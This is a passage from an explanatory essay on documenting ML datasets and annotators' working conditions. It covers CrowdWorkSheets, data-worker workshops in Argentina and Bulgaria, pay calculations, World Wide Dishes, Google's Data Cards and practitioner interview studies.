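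The team tells annotators beforehand that they can't withdraw their ratings, but lets them stop at any time. The team doesn't say whether someone who stops after 20 distressing tweets receives any of the $6.25.

### What annotators' demographics give away

Information about annotators' backgrounds helps dataset consumers interpret disagreement, but it can also identify the annotators. A creator might publish the gender (two options), age band (five), ethnicity (five) and politics (three) of 100 annotators, which gives 150 possible combinations. If annotators were spread across these at random, about half would have a combination no one else had. Real annotators cluster in the common combinations, so members of minorities are the easiest to identify.

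A unique combination of personal details is most dangerous when readers can guess who took part. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online conversations, has a table with a row for each of 17 annotators, all staff or students. The details include age band, gender, country, politics, religion, sexuality, and job or degree programme. The annotators may have agreed to this, but a colleague or classmate could probably recognise some of them. If someone also publishes their individual labels, that colleague or classmate could look up how they labelled a particular insult.

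Publishing only totals for the whole group, as McMillan-Major and Bender advise, is safer, and so is recruiting enough people with each combination of characteristics. Rastogi and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 people for each of their 30 groups, so a rater's gender, age band and ethnicity don't single anyone out. Recruiting enough people becomes much harder as the number of characteristics grows. Maurer and colleagues' findings suggest that combinations of characteristics and personal attitudes can explain labels better than broad categories do, so the details that would help consumers most are among the riskiest to publish.

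### A completed form: 18 volunteers in Spain

*An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software suggestions speed up video labelling. Eighteen people each divided ten videos into segments and marked each segment as normal or abnormal (criminal, accidental or catastrophic). Half of the videos came with suggested segments. Thirteen of the 18 worked faster with the suggestions.

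The researchers answer the CrowdWorkSheets questions in the paper's appendix. The annotators were unpaid volunteers, all Spanish, university-educated and affiliated with a university. The researchers acknowledge that people this similar may share an idea of what is normal. They also say they warned the volunteers about violent footage and removed the most intense videos.

The answer on harmful perspectives is "No. N/A". Yet under risks, the researchers write that they excluded people from significantly different nationalities and cultures, so that the annotators would share the researchers' sense of which images were too intense. They did this to protect people, but it still screened annotators by culture, which may well affect what someone considers abnormal. A reader of only the answers on selecting annotators would learn that all the annotators were Spanish, but not that the researchers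 had deliberately excluded others.

The paper calls the response "complete", but it omits the five questions on release and maintenance. According to the form, the researchers don't plan to release the annotations at this stage, while the main text announces a public dataset that includes the volunteers' final segments and their edit history. The missing questions cover whether the volunteers knew about the release and whether they could withdraw.

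The form and the main text also give different workloads. The form's instructions give a test length of under 30 minutes, with two to four minutes per video, while the main text gives a target of 8 to 12 minutes per video and an average session of about an hour. The measured averages were about two and a half minutes per video with suggestions and just over three without, which is within the form's range. The hour may have included training, but only the volunteers could say whether the task took longer than they had expected.

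### Why the dataset creator answers, and what that costs

Díaz and colleagues address all 25 questions to the dataset creator, whom they call the "dataset developer". The questions refer to "your task" and "your annotator pool", and to the annotators as "they". The creator also answers the questions about the annotators' own experience, reporting what annotators earned, whether they knew the risks and how they could communicate.

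There is a strong case for having the dataset's creator answer the questions. The creator chose the platform, set the pay and decided how to merge the labels, and is the only one who can explain those choices. The creator also has the records, whereas a crowdworker who rated 40 tweets doesn't know how many other people took part or why the team discarded 12 per cent of the data. If the creator answers, one identifiable party is responsible for false statements. Anonymous workers in several countries would be hard to contact and would need to be paid for the extra work.

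The form records what the creator offered, which may differ from what annotators experienced. A creator can truthfully report that a warning appeared on the first screen, even if annotators found it too vague to prepare them. The pay figure may leave out time that workers spent looking for tasks. Annotators may have had a way to complain but been afraid to use it. Díaz and colleagues report that requesters can block workers who give them feedback, and that workers often try to guess what the requester wants instead of asking about unclear instructions. A creator who received no complaints might therefore conclude that the instructions were clear even if they weren't.

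The tweet example shows how annotators' own accounts can be lost. The survey ends with a space for comments, and the team uses those from the pilots to improve its instructions. In the full study, most annotators leave the space blank, so the team drops all the comments from the released dataset. The comments that some annotators did write are the only documentation by annotators in the example. A dataset can include what annotators write. The one from Rastogi and colleagues keeps 5,372 comments from its raters, though these explain ratings of images and aren't necessarily about working conditions.

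Asking annotators a few extra questions would help without making them write the whole document. At the end of a paid batch, the creator could ask how long it took, whether any instructions were unclear and whether the warning was adequate. Their answers could appear in the form next to the creator's. Annotators who depend on the requester's approval might still hold back, so a third party would have to collect the answers and withhold names. Even then, the creator would have chosen the questions, which is one reason other researchers designed documentation with data workers in Bulgaria and Argentina.

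## Documentation designed with data workers in Bulgaria and Argentina

CrowdWorkSheets has questions about annotators' pay, risks and complaints, but the dataset creator answers them. Over two and a half years, Miceli, Yang and colleagues studied how two outsourcing companies documented their projects, then held workshops in which the data workers themselves redesigned the companies' forms (*Documenting Data Production Processes*, 2022).

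The companies appear under pseudonyms, Alamo in Buenos Aires and Action Data in Sofia. Both do impact sourcing, which means they recruit people from poor or marginalised groups and sell their work cheaply. Their annotators have human managers, whereas platforms such as Mechanical Turk manage people mostly through software. Annotators can therefore take a complaint to a manager, though the manager may not pass it on.

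### Two companies and their workers

Alamo had about 400 data workers, roughly half of them in Buenos Aires, where it recruited in slums and other very poor neighbourhoods. It paid the legal minimum wage. In 2019 this was worth $1.50 an hour according to Miceli and colleagues, and $1.70 according to Miceli and Posada's *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022). One large e-commerce company ordered 90 per cent of Alamo's projects.

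Action Data paid its workers by the piece. In 2019 it had around 60 freelancers, recruited from Middle Eastern refugees who had asylum in Bulgaria. By November 2021, workers in Syria did 90 per cent of its projects. A partner organisation, which the researchers call Ranua, recruited these workers. Most of the data workers in the "Bulgarian" workshops were therefore in Syria, with two organisations between them and the client.

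The researchers held 33 interviews with 15 data workers, 4 managers and 10 requesters, speaking to some people more than once. They also advised both companies during the project, so they were partly studying the results of their own advice. For example, Alamo began recording what its clients' products were for after the researchers suggested it.

The five workshops took place online in October and November 2021, two with Alamo and three with Action Data, and participants received €15 an hour. Alamo's managers attended its workshops. The company repeatedly declined to invite a client and turned down an extra session for workers alone, citing scheduling. Action Data's workers had a session to themselves, where their main concern was earning a living wage. Alamo's workers mostly asked for better access and clearer pages. Their fixed salaries may explain the difference, but they were also speaking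 in front of their managers.

### Documenting production instead of a dataset

A datasheet describes a finished dataset and is designed to be filled in by a creator who knows how the dataset was made. Miceli and colleagues argue that a datasheet leaves out too much when several organisations produce the data together and the instructions keep changing. They propose documenting data production by recording who did the work, under which instructions and conditions, and what changed during production.

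For the 200 tweets, a datasheet written at release might give the final definition of "hateful". A record of production would also show that an annotator asked on day three about tweets that quote a slur to condemn it, and that the requester changed the rule on day five. It would also show whether anyone corrected the earlier labels. If nobody did, the dataset contains labels based on two definitions, and a consumer who knows only the final definition could mistake the older labels for careless errors.

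The same record has to serve people with different needs. Miceli and colleagues call such a document a boundary object, which several groups can use for their own purposes while its core content stays the same. Their example is a city map, which a botanist uses to find gardens and an administrator uses to find political boundaries. A client might use a record of an annotation project to check that the labels follow the instructions, a manager to check that the client isn't demanding unpaid extra work, and an annotator to decide whether the job is worth taking. Google's Data Cards paper also draws on this idea.

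Miceli and colleagues want the document to preserve the groups' conflicting views instead of forcing a consensus. But a document can work as a boundary object between a client and a manager without the annotators ever seeing it, which is roughly what happened at Action Data.

### What the companies' own forms recorded

In 2019, Alamo mainly documented its workers' mistakes. The quality department turned individual results into a scoreboard that the whole company could see. After the researchers criticised this, Alamo put a former quality analyst, whom the paper calls Nati, in charge of a new system. Staff were asked what they needed, and the result was the Wiki, a set of pages for each project. Action Data's managers developed three forms of their own.

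| Document | Who writes it, and when | Who reads it | What goes in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki (Alamo) | Team leaders, sometimes with the client, throughout the project | Managers, some clients, workers who have access | Objective, performance measures, team, tools, description of the service, links and login details |
| Scope of Work (Action Data) | Managers, before work starts | Managers and the client | What the client wants done; responsibilities, payment, deadlines and later changes |
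| Dataset Documentation (Action Data) | Managers, during and after the project | The client, who may use it to show transparency | Information about the dataset |
| Post-mortem (Action Data) | Managers, after the project, with input from Ranua | Managers | Problems and challenges |

The Wiki was supposed to preserve knowledge when people left and to help workers learn about other projects. Some clients commented on the pages or edited them, and the largest client kept adding requirements. A team leader named Sole began to wonder whom the documentation was for. Keeping it up to date took a lot of time, and the researchers warned management that the burden of this work was falling on the data workers.

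Action Data used the Scope of Work partly to protect itself. If a client was dissatisfied or asked for something new, the company could point to the agreed instructions and show that its workers had followed them. The annotators got little protection from this. They saw only the task guidelines, which Ranua's managers translated into Arabic, while the forms were in English. According to workshop notes, labellers took part in documentation only when asked.

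Neither company had a good way of logging workers' questions. At Alamo, much of the explaining happened in conversation, and one team leader suggested keeping some record of it, such as a spreadsheet, email or chat. He doubted that automation would help. Participants also wanted the Wiki to have an edit history like Wikipedia's, since a worker who finds a new instruction needs to know what it replaced.

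### The workers' ten questions

In the workshops, the workers expressed what they wanted from documentation as questions. Miceli and colleagues list ten:

- Who is the requester? Workers wanted to know about its products and its past dealings with the company.
- Who else is working on the project?
- What kind of data is this, and where does it come from? The answer should include earlier uses, proof that the data comply with local regulations, and a warning about violent or offensive material.
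- What will the data be used for? Some workers suggested that clients with personal data promise in writing not to use it harmfully.
- What should be done with the data? This covers categories, difficult cases, the precision required, and the standards for accepting or rejecting work.
- What tools are used?
- How difficult and labour-intensive is the task?
- How much does the project pay each worker?
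- How has the project changed? Every update would have a date, a time and the name of the person who recorded it.
- What have we learned? A report at the end would cover difficult cases and whether the pay matched the time and effort.

Only clients and managers can answer most of these questions. Annotators would mainly contribute to the log of changes and the final report, and could help rate the difficulty. The workers were therefore asking mainly to be well informed, and only secondarily to write. When groups at Alamo designed an ideal process, they all focused on using documents rather than producing them. They wanted short checklists for entering information, pictures or videos for presenting it, a search function, and a glossary.

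Annotators can still add useful information. In the tweet example, an annotator's entry in the log might read: "Tweets that quote a slur to condemn it no longer count as hateful. We labelled 80 tweets before this change and haven't rechecked them." This would be enough to warn consumers about a problem that the requester may not have noticed. Recording the writer's name makes it easy to ask for details but could discourage complaints.

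### What each side left out

On the second day of Action Data's workshops, its workers met a client, a team of three from a Nordic university that was developing a system to raise the alarm when someone falls into the water at a harbour. The Syrian workers labelled thermal video for the system. Each group had to imagine what another group would need to know. The clients, playing the annotators, asked sensible questions about categories, unclear cases and precision. The annotators then added questions the clients had missed, about how much they would earn and whether the data could harm the people in it or the workers who had to watch it.

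The annotators cared about precision too, partly because it affected their income. Drawing a tighter outline around a person takes longer, but the client and managers usually agreed on the precision and the price without involving the annotators.

Pay was also the hardest thing to document fairly. Action Data's workers objected that management divided a project's pay equally among the team, regardless of how much each person did, and that they had no say in the team's size. If a project brings in $600 for the annotators, six people get $100 each, but ten get only $60 each. The workers wanted the documentation to show pay but keep individual earnings private. With equal shares, it can't fully do both, because anyone who knows the total and the size of the team can work out what each member earned.

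At Alamo, the main conflict was over access to the Wiki. Workers asked managers to trust them with complete versions, and the managers replied that clients often asked them to restrict access. Some workers hadn't realised they could look at other projects' pages.

One of Alamo's projects shows why secrecy can be hard to justify. An e-commerce client wanted pictures of real and fake identity cards to train a program that screens them. According to Miceli and Posada, workers had to photograph their own cards and those of relatives, then alter some of the pictures. Many workers had questions, and a manager described having to convince them that nothing bad would happen to their cards while not revealing too much of the client's idea, because Alamo had signed a confidentiality agreement. The workers signed consent forms, but people who hand over a parent's identity card have a strong claim to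 know how it will be used.

### Whose view the instructions contain

Miceli and Posada examined 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews, 41 of them with data workers at Alamo and on three platforms operating in Venezuela. The word *dispositif* in their title comes from the philosopher Michel Foucault and means the network of texts, habits, institutions and objects through which power works. In data work, it includes the instructions, workers' dependence on their jobs, and the software that allows only certain answers.

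Many instructions treated American categories as universal. In one task, workers chose a person's race from a list containing White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous. Many of the Latin American workers said this division made no sense to them. In another set of instructions, "foreign language" meant any language other than English. A worker called Gonzalo said requesters wouldn't count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino reader would. An annotator who labelled it hateful risked being marked wrong.

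Some instructions left out real situations. One set for labelling street scenes had a rule for pedestrians sitting on the ground or on benches but none for people lying there, and the requester later added a label for them. The omission matters if the pictures are for a driverless car. Someone who lives in a city where people sleep on the pavement might have pointed it out at the start.

The platforms gave workers little reason to speak up. Some instructions threatened to ban workers and withhold their pay for inaccurate answers, and "accurate" meant what the requester expected. The Venezuelan workers earned about $20 a week on average, and they said the monthly minimum wage was around $1 in March 2021. They couldn't withdraw anything until they had accumulated between $5 and $12, and if they were banned before then, they lost everything they had earned. One worker with diabetes depended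 on the platform to pay for insulin. Another, Juan, lost his account without explanation and believed that asking about it in the platform's chat group would also lead to a ban.

Workers also complied for reasons other than fear. Most of Alamo's workers said that when in doubt they would follow the requester's opinion, because the requester knew what the system was for. They also generally preferred Alamo to their previous jobs. The study can't separate deference from fear, and it may have missed more isolated workers because it recruited its Venezuelan participants largely through online support groups. But the threats appear in the instructions themselves, so the conclusion that they discourage questions doesn't depend on a representative sample.

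Data workers already write documentation for one another. In private online groups, Venezuelan workers shared guides that explained tasks in Spanish, with translated definitions, examples and advice on avoiding bans. Dataset consumers could learn a lot from these guides about which instructions were unclear. The guides could also change what a dataset's agreement rate means. Platforms check workers' answers partly by comparing them with other people's, and many guides help workers stay close to the majority. If five annotators use the same guide, their agreement may show only that they all followed its advice.

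### Twelve dollars an hour on paper

A requester's account of pay can be incomplete. For example, a requester who pays 10 cents per item and assumes that each takes 30 seconds to label would record a rate of $12 an hour, based on 120 items an hour.

Now suppose that items really take 60 seconds, because many of them are ambiguous. The annotator labels 60 an hour and earns $6. Suppose also that every hour of labelling brings 18 unpaid minutes of searching for tasks and reading instructions. The annotator now spends 78 minutes, or 1.3 hours, to earn those $6:

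$6 ÷ 1.3 hours ≈ $4.62 an hour.

The requester hasn't necessarily lied. The price per item is correct, and the 30 seconds may come from a test by a researcher who already knew the instructions. That time estimate causes most of the error. If each item did take 30 seconds, the annotator would still earn about $9.23 an hour after counting the unpaid minutes. The requester would have to pay 26 cents an item for the annotator to earn $12 an hour under the slower conditions.

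The platform may record how long each item took, but it is unlikely to record how long annotators spent looking for work elsewhere or asking a friend to translate the instructions, so annotators are the best source for that. A useful form would therefore report the price per item, the requester's estimate of the time, and the annotators' own estimates side by side. If the two estimates differ by a factor of two, the reader can see that the hourly rate is doubtful without deciding which is right.

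### Objections to documentation by annotators

The confidentiality agreements annotators sign are a serious obstacle to publishing a client's name or unreleased product plans, but much less of an obstacle to noting that an item took a minute or that a category was unclear. The requester could state in the contract that annotators may disclose time spent, pay, instructions and distressing content. Without such a clause, workers have to guess what is safe to say, and many would reasonably say nothing. Miceli and Posada found that workers often signed English-language confidentiality agreements without fully understanding them.

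Clients may also want to keep the whole document secret, especially if they never intend to release the dataset. Outsiders then get no benefit, but the document can still help the next team of annotators, and the client learns of faulty instructions in time to correct them. This gives clients a good commercial reason to collect workers' comments but little reason to publish them, so documentation for private datasets is likely to stay secret.

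Annotators may also fear reprisal and write that everything was fine. A form full of such answers would be worse than an empty one because it would look like independent confirmation. Having a third party collect the answers and withhold names works better for hundreds of crowdworkers than for a team of 13, whose manager may recognise a complaint by its style. A small team could send its comments through a union or publish a joint statement, but this too offers limited protection if the manager knows who usually complains.

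Documentation takes time, and at Alamo it had already become a burden. The obvious solution is to pay workers for that time. If each of the 60 people who annotated the 200 tweets spent 15 minutes answering questions at $12 an hour, it would cost $180. That is small compared with the cost of finding out later that a third of them had misunderstood the task. For a very large dataset, the creator could question a random sample of annotators. Piece rates are a bad way to pay for the answers because they reward whoever writes the least.

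High turnover is a good reason to start documentation earlier, since workers may have left by the time anyone writes the datasheet. It is a weaker reason for the claim, sometimes made, that workers can't be authors. Alamo created the Wiki partly because people took their knowledge with them when they left. If workers filled in a dated log during the project, their entries would remain after they left, though they might not be available to explain or correct them.

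The objection that consultation changes little if workers have no power is harder to answer. Founders and managers led the design of the first prototypes at both companies, and Miceli and colleagues acknowledge that the prototypes reflected business priorities. The companies also influenced which workers the researchers could meet. After the workshops, the researchers helped arrange talks between the Syrian workers and Action Data's management, but they don't report that pay went up. Their ten questions are a basis for guidelines, and the paper gives no example of a released dataset whose documentation answers them.

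To be authors and not just be consulted, annotators need at least the right to include a statement that the requester disagrees with. The requester should be able to reply, because annotators can be mistaken about why a batch was rejected or how a client will use the data. But if a manager can delete the annotators' statement, the documentation is still the manager's account, even if it quotes workers.

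### Did workers' accounts reach the dataset's documentation?

Several recent projects have given people who produce data a larger say, which offers some evidence of what is feasible. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers formulate their own research questions and investigate the material and political conditions of their jobs. The workers' accounts are about their work and aren't part of a particular dataset's documentation.

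*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026), a project with the African Content Moderators Union, traced data work to 43 of the continent's 55 countries and identified 17 major firms. Five union members are co-authors. They contributed their knowledge of the companies to the map, and their experiences helped determine the questions in a survey that 81 people answered. The survey found short contracts, routine overwork and wages below national averages.

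All five had already left their outsourcing companies, and they say that the end of their contracts fits a pattern of retaliation for their advocacy. Their case shows that data workers can write about their industry in detail, though this may be easier once they no longer have a job to lose. Buyers of data from one of the 17 firms could learn from the survey what conditions are common in the industry, but not what the annotators of the dataset they bought earned.

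Gao and colleagues came closer to combining the two kinds of record. They held workshops on news reports about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The project had 79 participants from 35 countries, many of them activists, journalists or researchers who knew the subject well. The aim was to label both harmful reporting, such as blaming the victim, and good practice.

The participants changed the categories. They added one for passive wording that excuses the killer, and they pointed out that the English example "passionate outburst" had been badly translated into Spanish as *crimen pasional*, a phrase long used to excuse such murders. Later, 28 of them continued annotating from home and used a shared online board to record observations and suggest further changes. Two also proposed studying the disagreements in the labels.

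These comments influenced the dataset, and the board is a form of documentation by annotators. But it was a working record for the people in the project, not a statement that accompanies the data. Someone who receives only the final labels would see a category for passive wording but not who had asked for it or why.

The organisers also struggled to decide how much to pay. Participants in the later workshops received $60, or $100 if they led a group. Annotators working at home received a base payment of $40, plus up to $150 more if they labelled more articles. Someone could label a single article for $40, while someone who labelled 60 would have received at most $190, or about $3.17 per article. The organisers deliberately tried not to reward productivity alone, and the feedback was mostly positive. But they didn't announce the amounts beforehand because they were still discussing them, which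 shows that even sympathetic requesters can leave annotators unsure of their pay while they are working.

World Wide Dishes is the clearest test because it has a full datasheet. The dataset describes 765 dishes, which volunteers submitted through an online form in 2024. "Community ambassadors" recruited people they knew, explained the form and checked the entries for their regions. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) reports that contributors and ambassadors also influenced the questions on the form. Community members suggested many of the details it collects, such as utensils and the time of day when people eat a dish.

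The datasheet appears in *The World Wide recipe* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset. Its authors answer the questions, describe the volunteers in the third person, and state that neither contributors nor ambassadors received any money. But the authors and data workers overlap more than usual. All the core organisers also submitted dishes and acted as ambassadors, and they invited some of the most active participants to become co-authors. Most of the volunteers did not write the documentation.

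Nine of the organisers later gave Hall and colleagues a fuller account of the year-long project, separate from the datasheet, by recording or writing down their experiences. They describe contributors calling their mothers and grandmothers for information, and ambassadors who felt uneasy about asking friends to work for nothing. A table of submissions also shows that one person submitted the 33 Philippine dishes and four people submitted the 85 Algerian dishes, which matters to anyone using the data to test a program on Algerian food.

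Some of this would have fitted easily into the datasheet. The entire answer to the question of whether anyone preprocessed, cleaned or labelled the data is "Yes." Other answers mention removing duplicates and pictures without a suitable licence. Only the later paper reports that some contributors from the Democratic Republic of Congo wrote in French, and that the organisers translated their entries by machine before a native speaker checked them. The people who filled in the datasheet had done this work themselves, so they knew these details. The datasheet needed either a question that required such details or an ambassador with the right to add them.

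## Data Cards and documentation inside companies

Alamo's Wiki and Action Data's forms served small outsourcing companies. In a large technology company, dozens of teams may make datasets for one another, and the person who needs to know about a dataset may be a lawyer or product manager who never opens the files. Gebru and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun trying out datasheets with product teams. Google later developed its own format, the Data Card, which *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes as a structured summary of the essential facts about a dataset.

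### Blocks, levels of detail and readers

A Data Card is made of blocks. In the template, each block has a title, a question and a space for the answer, which may be a choice from a list, a number, a table, a chart or a paragraph. Related blocks share a row, and the detail increases from left to right, so readers can skim the left-hand column and read across only the rows they need.

Anyone who adds a subject to the template writes at least three questions about it, one at each level of detail. Pushkarna and colleagues name the levels after optical instruments and use sensitive personal details as their example:

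- A telescope gives an overview and applies to many datasets. Does the dataset contain sensitive details, and if so which (race, religion, disability and so on)?
- A periscope covers the particular dataset. Did the creators collect each detail on purpose, or could someone infer it from the rest?
- A microscope is about reasons. Why did the creators include these details, and how might that affect the dataset's use?

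Telescope questions are the easiest to answer and the least useful. Microscope questions are the hardest, because the writer has to explain what the team knows but has never written down. Software can often answer periscope questions, such as those about size and statistics, and may be more accurate than a person. This approach is more practical than the general objection to automation in Datasheets for Datasets.

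Pushkarna and colleagues distinguish three groups of people. Producers make the dataset or its documentation. Agents, who include reviewers and policy specialists as well as developers, read the card to decide whether and how to use the dataset. Users are the people who use the resulting products. Data Cards are only for agents, and users are supposed to get a simpler document. Someone whose post the tweet filter deletes is therefore not an intended reader. Producers also assumed that their readers were experts in both the subject and the technology, but few were.

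The dataset creator is expected to write the datasheet. For a Data Card, the team should fill in the card while making the dataset, and assign each field to whoever is best placed to answer it. An engineer might explain the filtering, and a lawyer might explain the licence. This suits a company where no one person knows everything about a dataset. But the template lists the card's authors together at the top, so a reader who doubts one answer may not know whom to ask.

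### What the template covers about annotators

The annotations section is much more detailed than the general datasheet's questions about labelling. Producers state whether the annotation was done by experts, employees, contractors, crowdworkers, an outsourced team or software. They report the number of labels, the number of annotators per item and a measure of quality, such as agreement between annotators. They also summarise the instructions, the rule for settling disagreements and any test questions with known answers.

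Further blocks cover how many annotators there were, whether they were paid, how the team selected and trained them, and the average cost per task. Three blocks give the percentage of annotators by language, location and gender.

Because the percentages are separate, readers can't tell how the groups overlap. If half of 60 annotators are women and half live in India, the number of women in India could be anything from 0 to 30. This protects annotators' privacy but hides which groups are missing. The cost field can make annotators' pay look higher than it is. If a vendor charges 20 cents a task and passes on 8 cents to the annotator, a producer can truthfully enter 20 cents.

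Producers complete this section and are instructed to describe "the annotator pool(s)". Pushkarna and colleagues also count labellers and raters as producers, in a subgroup they call "adjacent". If the best-placed person should answer each question, annotators should say whether their instructions were clear, but the section has no block for this. For rows that don't apply, the template refers producers to slide 38 of a document on Google's internal network, which other organisations can't use.

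A finished card in the paper shows how little of this information may reach readers. It covers MIAP, a set of 100,000 photographs in which annotators drew boxes around people and judged their apparent gender and age. The card describes the annotators in one sentence, as paid workers in India recruited through vendors, and doesn't give their number, pay, languages or genders. Their location is useful because the card also warns that norms of gender expression vary across cultures. The card also includes a useful detail about the labeling rules, which told annotators to choose the older age group when unsure between two.

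### Twelve teams and 22 cards

Pushkarna and colleagues developed the Data Cards format over 24 months with 12 teams, which produced 22 cards. The teams ranged from four to more than 20 members. Nine outsiders, from fields including law and policy, marked up printed drafts. Thirty experts from 16 teams in the company also spent three days on exercises about what they needed from documentation. They quickly thought of examples of bad documentation but couldn't name an excellent one.

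The Data Cards template covers 31 themes, and 191 people took part in a survey on which mattered most. The ranking would help anyone who wants to shorten the form, but the paper doesn't report it.

Many of the more than 18 producers observed at work copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the template, and they copied its errors too. Bender and Friedman had feared something similar if data statements became compulsory. Producers also deleted blocks, reworded questions and wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. The "N/A" answers were especially unhelpful, because readers had said they wanted to know whether a missing fact was unknown, irrelevant or secret.

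At first, two people unfamiliar with the dataset reviewed each new card, but their comments were often too vague to act on. The designers then gave reviewers five headings: accountability, usefulness, quality, consequences of use, and risks. Reviewers rate the card under each heading from "poor" to "outstanding", cite evidence and suggest an improvement. This partly addresses the complaint in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* that datasheets lack a scoring rubric.

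Two case studies show what writing a card can change. For MIAP, reviewers asked why about 40 per cent of the age labels were "unknown". The team found that many people appeared very small, with 30 per cent of boxes covering less than 1 per cent of the picture, and added a section on box sizes. Of the boxes with both gender and age unknown, 48.5 per cent were that small, compared with 17.2 per cent of those with both known. Size therefore explains only some of the unknown labels, and the card also mentions people who are partly hidden.

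The case study in the paper's main text wrongly describes this dataset as 100,000 boxes in 30,000 images, while the card lists 454,331 boxes in 100,000 images. The smaller figures are roughly the number of boxes missing from an earlier dataset and the number of images that contain them.

The other team, which had collected biographies from Wikipedia to test translation software, spent about 20 hours on its card. Discussing the card led the team to agree on a definition of perceived gender, based on gendered words in the text, and to rethink some design decisions, which delayed the project. This is better evidence that documentation prompts reflection than the datasheets paper offers, though it comes from a team working with one of the format's designers. Both teams started their cards after finishing the dataset, and Pushkarna and colleagues concede that this made the work feel much heavier.

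### The Playbook and its critics

In November 2022, Google released a set of 33 group activities for teams creating Data Cards. *The Data Cards Playbook* (Pushkarna and Zaldivar, 2022) divides the material into four modules. In Ask, a team decides what transparency means for its dataset and who the readers are. In Inspect, it looks for gaps in its template. In Answer, it completes the card, and in Audit, it checks the result before publication.

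One Data Cards workshop exercise from Google Research includes a 15-minute step and ends with a checklist. By then the team should have defined the goals of the dataset, the goals of the card, what the card covers, and when the card doesn't work. A group working on health data interviewed the people concerned and voted on which standard questions to drop. A data operations team used its card from the first request for a dataset until the handover, and collected information about the annotation from the vendors that employed the annotators.

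*Power to the People* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) examines an earlier version of the Playbook alongside two community projects. In one, more than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves to build translation tools for African languages. They had no fixed roles and voted on meeting agendas. In the other, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days, then refused to let companies have the data.

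Birhane and colleagues object that participants in the Playbook, by comparison, receive predefined roles and narrow tasks. They help improve a dataset's documentation but have little or no room to negotiate what the AI system is for. A well-documented dataset can still help a government target refugees, and a more accurate system may make the harm worse. The critics do credit the exercises with encouraging reflection and trust. All seven critics worked or had interned at Google or its sister company DeepMind.

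In the designers' defence, Pushkarna and Zaldivar say that the Playbook doesn't by itself solve fairness, accountability or transparency, and a documentation workshop is a poor place to settle refugee policy. Birhane and colleagues themselves argue that participation organised by private companies can't replace democratic decisions. Fixed tasks also let busy people contribute, and the activities in Ask give readers a say in what the card should explain, so they do more than fill in a form.

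This answers the point about misuse better than the point about power. Māori speakers could withhold their recordings, whereas a participant in a Playbook exercise can propose a question but has no stated right to stop a dataset. A team could invite annotators, but the people Pushkarna and colleagues describe on the teams that made the 22 cards are engineers, scientists, analysts and program managers.

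### What 14 practitioners wanted

The Data Cards paper is its designers' account of their own format. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, give a less flattering picture of documentation in a company. Four of the five authors worked at Microsoft, and two of those had co-written the datasheets paper. The paper draws on interviews with 14 practitioners from four teams at one large, unnamed technology company. The interviewees included data scientists, software engineers, researchers and a project manager.

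Heger and colleagues interviewed each of the 14 participants twice in the summer of 2020. Between the interviews, they asked them to answer 51 datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with. Twelve participants chose datasets for internal use only. Ten chose streaming datasets, which continuously receive new data, although the study was meant for people documenting fixed datasets.

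Participants thought documentation would preserve knowledge when colleagues left, help newcomers, make datasets easier to find and protect staff from blame. One summed up its purpose as "Keep me out of trouble and keep me from being interrupted." They mostly wanted to know whether they had permission to use a dataset, and paid less attention to whether they should. They didn't connect the questions with preventing harm until the interviewers prompted them. Many data scientists considered the code that produced a dataset its best documentation. Code can show exactly which tweets a program deleted, but it rarely shows why, and it won't show what the annotators earned.

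The questions about the future were among the hardest. One participant called the question about possible harms "too broad", and another said they couldn't predict the future. Five said there were no tasks for which their dataset was unsuitable, or gave a similar answer. Questions about time made little sense for streaming data. One participant, asked when the data was collected, said collection had started when the company was founded.

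Other difficulties depended on the participant's job. People who trained models often didn't know how the data had been collected, while engineers closer to the source struggled with questions about labelling. Only one participant asked a colleague to confirm an answer. This supports the Data Card's approach of dividing the questions among people, provided someone is responsible for collecting the answers.

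Heger and colleagues analysed 11 datasheets and found only one that was consistently detailed. Its author spent five to six hours on the exercise, but only one or two of them on the datasheet questions. The others took between 30 minutes and three hours. Most participants answered the opening yes/no part of a question and ignored the request for details. One participant explained the lack of enthusiasm: "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

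The practitioners Heger and colleagues interviewed wanted a searchable form with drop-down menus that hid irrelevant questions. They wanted it built into the software they already used, linked to the code and earlier versions, and filled in automatically wherever possible. Heger and colleagues accept most of this but would not automate answers to questions that call for judgement. They also want forms to include explanations of why a question matters. For example, a dataset creator who reports what crowdworkers earned could see guidance on fair wages.

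Heger and colleagues say their study isn't an evaluation of datasheets, because participants received all the questions at once in a 15-page document, without the advice on when to answer them, and nobody's job depended on the result. But practitioners at other companies also have trouble with documentation. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, which found documentation to be one of the biggest difficulties in putting machine learning into use.

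### Have companies improved?

Companies' documentation practices have improved to some extent, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies published up to August 2025. Studies from before 2023 often found no documentation of ethical risks. More recent ones describe standard procedures and staff responsible for them, and some practitioners' performance targets now include good documentation. However, much of the newer documentation covers what models do and how they fail, so it doesn't necessarily improve the record of their training data.

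Teams still follow different standards, nobody is sure who is responsible for a document, and models change faster than staff can update the paperwork. Some practitioners worry that documentation is becoming a compliance exercise.

Deng and colleagues also report progress for annotators. Early studies found that companies handed labelling to vendors and took little interest in the workers' knowledge or welfare. Some teams have since written guidelines on pay, offered mental health support or improved communication between engineers and annotators. However, the review excludes studies based only on crowdworkers, and only nine of its 161 studies include participants from Asia, so it is better evidence of what companies say they do than of what annotators experience.

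### What developers publish about their leading models

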